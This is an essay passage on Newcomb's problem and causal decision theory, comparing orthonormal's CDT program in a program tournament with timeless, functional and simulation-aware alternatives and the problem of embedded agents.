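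The economist Robin Hanson made the same distinction in a comment on Scott Aaronson's *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2006), a blog post about Newcomb's problem. Hanson thought that a person whom the predictor is still studying does better by being the sort who will open one box, while a person already at the boxes does better by opening both. Game theorists call this time-inconsistency. Aaronson, a computer scientist, answered that the problem is strange because it makes those two moments identical. In the tournament they are clearly separate, since the programmer acts at the first and X at the second.

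Most research on games between programs concerns the programmer's choice of which program to submit. On AXRP in 2026, Oesterheld described a setting in which players may submit any program, even one that cooperates only if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". Ordinary causal reasoning is enough to produce cooperation there. Suppose the other player has submitted a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. With the Primer's payoffs, submitting a copy earns 50, while submitting any other program earns at most 30.

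A reader of Part II saw the same structure in climate policy. Two parliaments each pass a binding law that makes their own country's emissions cuts depend on the other's, and the laws then determine both countries' cuts, as programs would. The reader reported a proof that, when the countries may also change their choices jointly, the stable outcomes are exactly those that both prefer to no cuts at all and that neither can improve on without hurting the other. The parliaments need no new decision theory to reach these outcomes, since each law causes the other country's response.

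In a comment, Orthonormal briefly thought that the CDT program could exploit this. A clever version might output a mathematical object that evaluates to either cooperate or defect depending on Y's code, rather than choosing one of those moves directly. Orthonormal later marked the comment as false. An agent that treats its output as separate from the rest of the graph would still prefer an object that always defects. The retraction is right, because adding options doesn't change what Y reads. Y still has X's code, so X still holds Y's move fixed when comparing the options.

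The commenter was unconvinced, and some writers would rather stop treating the decision theories as rivals. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the disputed recommendations as something like cooperating with one's past self. On that reading, timeless decision theory and its relatives address how a programmer should design an agent, while orthonormal's CDT program addresses what someone already standing at the boxes should choose. The program is a fair model of the choice at the boxes, but its low score is little evidence of how a causal decision theorist would design an agent.

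### Where the causal graph comes from

The same commenter also objected that CDT is only a rule for using a causal model, and that two-boxing comes from the model of physics that most causal decision theorists assume. If Omega filled the box after the choice, they would all one-box. A causal decision theorist who believed that perfect prediction amounts to information travelling back in time would one-box in the standard version too.

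The decision rule is separate from the causal model. In the causal graphs that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the act's node to a trial value, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and follows the arrows that lead out. If X's code has one arrow to X's output and another to P's output, setting X's output cuts the first arrow and doesn't change P's output, so two-boxing comes out ahead by 1. If an arrow runs from X's output to P's output instead, the same rule gives 100 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. If the predictor in this second graph is imperfect and is right with probability r, one-boxing averages 100r and two-boxing averages 100(1 − r) + 1, so one-boxing wins whenever r exceeds 50.5%.

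But that extra arrow is wrong for the tournament. If a fault in the computer flipped X's output from 2 to 1 just before N calculated the payoffs, P would still leave the box empty, because P's output depends only on X's code, which still leads to 2. An arrow from X's output to P's would imply that the fault fills the box. It's also not obvious that the original puzzle allows the arrow. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the philosopher Robert Nozick explicitly ruled out backward causation when he presented Newcomb's problem in 1969.

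There are less drastic ways to change the graph. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) tries to show that cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational. He introduces a kind of equilibrium in which the players' acts may be correlated, and joint cooperation is the best such equilibrium for both players. Because these equilibria seem to conflict with ordinary ideas about causation, he analyses the standard causal structure of a decision and then moves to what he calls a reflexive point of view, in which the agent's picture of the situation includes its own decision. The decision can then have an influence apart from the act that carries it out.

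In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky moves the intervention further from the act by having the agent perform Pearl's surgery on a node that stands for the logical output of its computation. In N, this node would have arrows to X's output and to P's conclusion about X. Setting the node to 1 gives 100 and setting it to 2 gives 1, so the agent one-boxes.

Whether these agents still follow CDT depends partly on what makes the theory causal, which philosophers disagree about. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a theory built on counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, differs from CDT and improves on it. In reply, Gallow notes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of CDT relied on counterfactuals and scarcely mentioned causation.

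Counterfactuals alone don't settle Newcomb's problem. "If X had output 1, the box would have been full" is false if one holds the past fixed and changes only the output, but true if one reasons backwards to the different code that would have produced a 1. Causal decision theorists ordinarily don't reason backwards in this way. According to LessWrong's wiki page on causal decision theory, defenders of theories like Yudkowsky's commonly hope that a finished version would also look causal because it would use counterfactuals, "just different ones", about what would follow if a computation had a different result. The page acknowledges that nobody has yet given a full formal account of these counterfactuals.

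Pearl's graphs may be unable to supply that account. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant argued that decisions call for diagrams in which some variables are abstract copies of others, and that Pearl's framework handles such copies badly. He thinks every decision involves some of this, because an agent acts on a model of the consequences of its actions. If he is right, drawing one more node on the graph is not enough to add the one Yudkowsky proposes.

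In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a later theory in the same family and asks why an agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. The agent then wouldn't have to imagine a fixed calculation giving a different answer. But this supposition brings back the programmer's question, since X's kind is settled before the round begins.

If causal decision theory requires outcomes to depend causally on options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, then orthonormal's program has the right graph for the tournament. An agent with Yudkowsky's node isn't following causal decision theory, because the result of an abstract computation isn't an event that happens at some time and influences P's move. Spohn's agent is harder to classify. A decision made during the round comes too late to have shaped the code that P reads, and anything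 earlier looks more like a disposition than a choice.

### An agent that might be the prediction

Aaronson's argument for one-boxing changes neither the rule nor the direction of causation. He proposed that "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A person could let the choice depend on any stray thought. In Aaronson's example, someone opens one box because the letters in a few childhood memories add up to an odd number. A predictor that never fails would have to account for every such thought, so Aaronson concluded that it must be running a copy of the person. The person then can't know whether they are the original or the copy.

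*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* turns this into a calculation. In the post, Omega first scans the real agent and runs a copy of it in a fake version of the problem. Omega then fills or empties the real box based on the copy's choice, and the real agent makes its own choice. The copy's choice comes before the prediction and causes it, so no causation runs backwards in time.

The post assigns the agent a 50% chance of being the copy. If the agent is the copy, it treats the real agent's choice as a coin toss. If it is real, it treats the contents of the box as a coin toss. Under these assumptions, the real agent's average winnings are as follows.

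| | If the chooser is the copy | If the chooser is real | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| Two-boxing | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

The coin tosses make no difference to the comparison. Let p be the probability of being the copy. If the chooser is the copy, one-boxing puts another $1,000,000 in front of the real agent. If the chooser is real, one-boxing gives up $1,000. The average gain from one-boxing is therefore

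p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000,

which is positive when p exceeds 1/1001. Someone who thought it 99.8% likely that they were real should still leave the visible $1,000 on the table.

The post extends the argument to counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid the $100. The post assumes that Omega runs a copy of the agent only after heads. An agent with a 50% chance of being that copy gains $499,950 on average by paying.

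Some readers of the post objected that CDT cannot allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. Radford Neal, who discusses the same view in a paper on anthropic reasoning, replied that the copy and the original are two people making two decisions. Not knowing which of them you are is unusual, but CDT can handle this kind of uncertainty. Neal compared it to knowing from family lore that you descend from a famous person, but not whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

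Orthonormal's program can't reason this way. If P ran X on the same inputs that N gives it, X couldn't distinguish the two runs. But X tries out values only in the payoff calculation, so it always calculates as if it were the run that gets paid, which amounts to setting p to zero. A program that allowed for the possibility that it was the run inside P would gain 100p − (1 − p) in N's units by one-boxing, so it would one-box if p were above 1/101.

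The argument works only if the predictor runs the agent, the agent cannot tell the runs apart, and the copy cares about the real agent's money. The post's author admits that this last assumption may be where the theory fails. A copy that wanted money for itself would have no reason to make someone else rich. Aaronson stipulated that the goal is to maximise what the "you" in the real world earns.

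The first of these assumptions fails in N as orthonormal set it up, because P can prove what X will output without running it. X can read P's code and see this, so it should set p to zero and take both boxes. A commenter, Wolfgang, had raised much the same objection to Aaronson, arguing that a predictor need not reproduce a whole mind to learn which box it will pick. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Aaronson replied by defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. That definition is hard to accept for X, because both of its branches end in two-boxing, and a proof can show this while leaving out everything else about how X runs.

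A program that wrongly set p to one half would do well against a P that only proves things. It would one-box, P would prove that it did, and the box would be full. This gives a programmer a good reason to install the false belief about where the program is, but it gives X no reason to hold it. The simulation argument therefore doesn't change orthonormal's result for N. It is a stronger objection to extending that result to every version of Newcomb's problem, because a causal decision theorist facing a predictor that runs copies has a reason to one-box that the program cannot represent.

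### A world divided in advance

Another commenter on Part III objected that orthonormal's programs all receive decision problems in which somebody has already divided the world into the agent X, the other agent Y and the "dumb matter" of the game G. The real world doesn't divide cleanly in this way. The commenter wanted orthonormal at least to acknowledge the problem of recognising oneself and other agents in the world, and to say how an agent might solve it in principle. A later reader noticed that the comment had no reply and asked whether orthonormal had responded elsewhere.

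The comments on Part II contain a partial defence of the model. Orthonormal described the project there as outlining programs that a person with a good theorem prover could write, and comparing how they do in a simple tournament. One reader therefore saw no point in practical worries such as how to prove that a physical computer runs the code it is claimed to run. That limit is reasonable for a tournament, but it leaves open how far the results apply outside one.

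The limit leaves out a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant describe. An agent that is part of its environment can't treat that environment as a function from actions to results, and it has to reason about itself as one more physical system made of parts. X doesn't face this difficulty because G is a function of two outputs, with the place for X's output already marked.

Without that mark, even the plain CDT program would have to determine which output was its own. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a reply to an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, questions whether the word "you" must pick out a single physical instance of an algorithm. Orthonormal's model settles this in advance by giving X the information that it is player 1, so X never considers whether it is a copy inside the predictor.

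Still, when philosophers present CDT, they usually don't require the agent to discover its options either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, begins with a given set of options that make up a decision problem. On this point, orthonormal's program is no less realistic than the theory it models.

The objection applies more strongly to the programs meant to replace CDT. The CDT program leaves its copies alone, so it only needs to find the one place in the world where its output takes effect. A program that also substitutes inside the predictor has to find every place where something depends on its code. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* describes identifying which structures count as computing a given function as a deep problem, and doesn't claim to solve it.

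A small example shows how substitution can go wrong without a division. Suppose X in fact outputs 2, and one game pays $5 whatever X does. Another pays

$5 + $1,000 × (X's output − 2).

With the real X, both games pay $5, because the second term is zero. If 1 is substituted for X's output, the first game still pays $5, but the second takes $995 away. If an agent searched the world for its own copies and was allowed to replace any part with another that gave the same result, it could turn the first game into the second before substituting. It could also make one-boxing appear to pay any amount by changing the $1,000 to another figure, so spurious counterfactuals would return. Orthonormal's programs avoid this because the tournament gives them G's code with the places for the two outputs already labelled.
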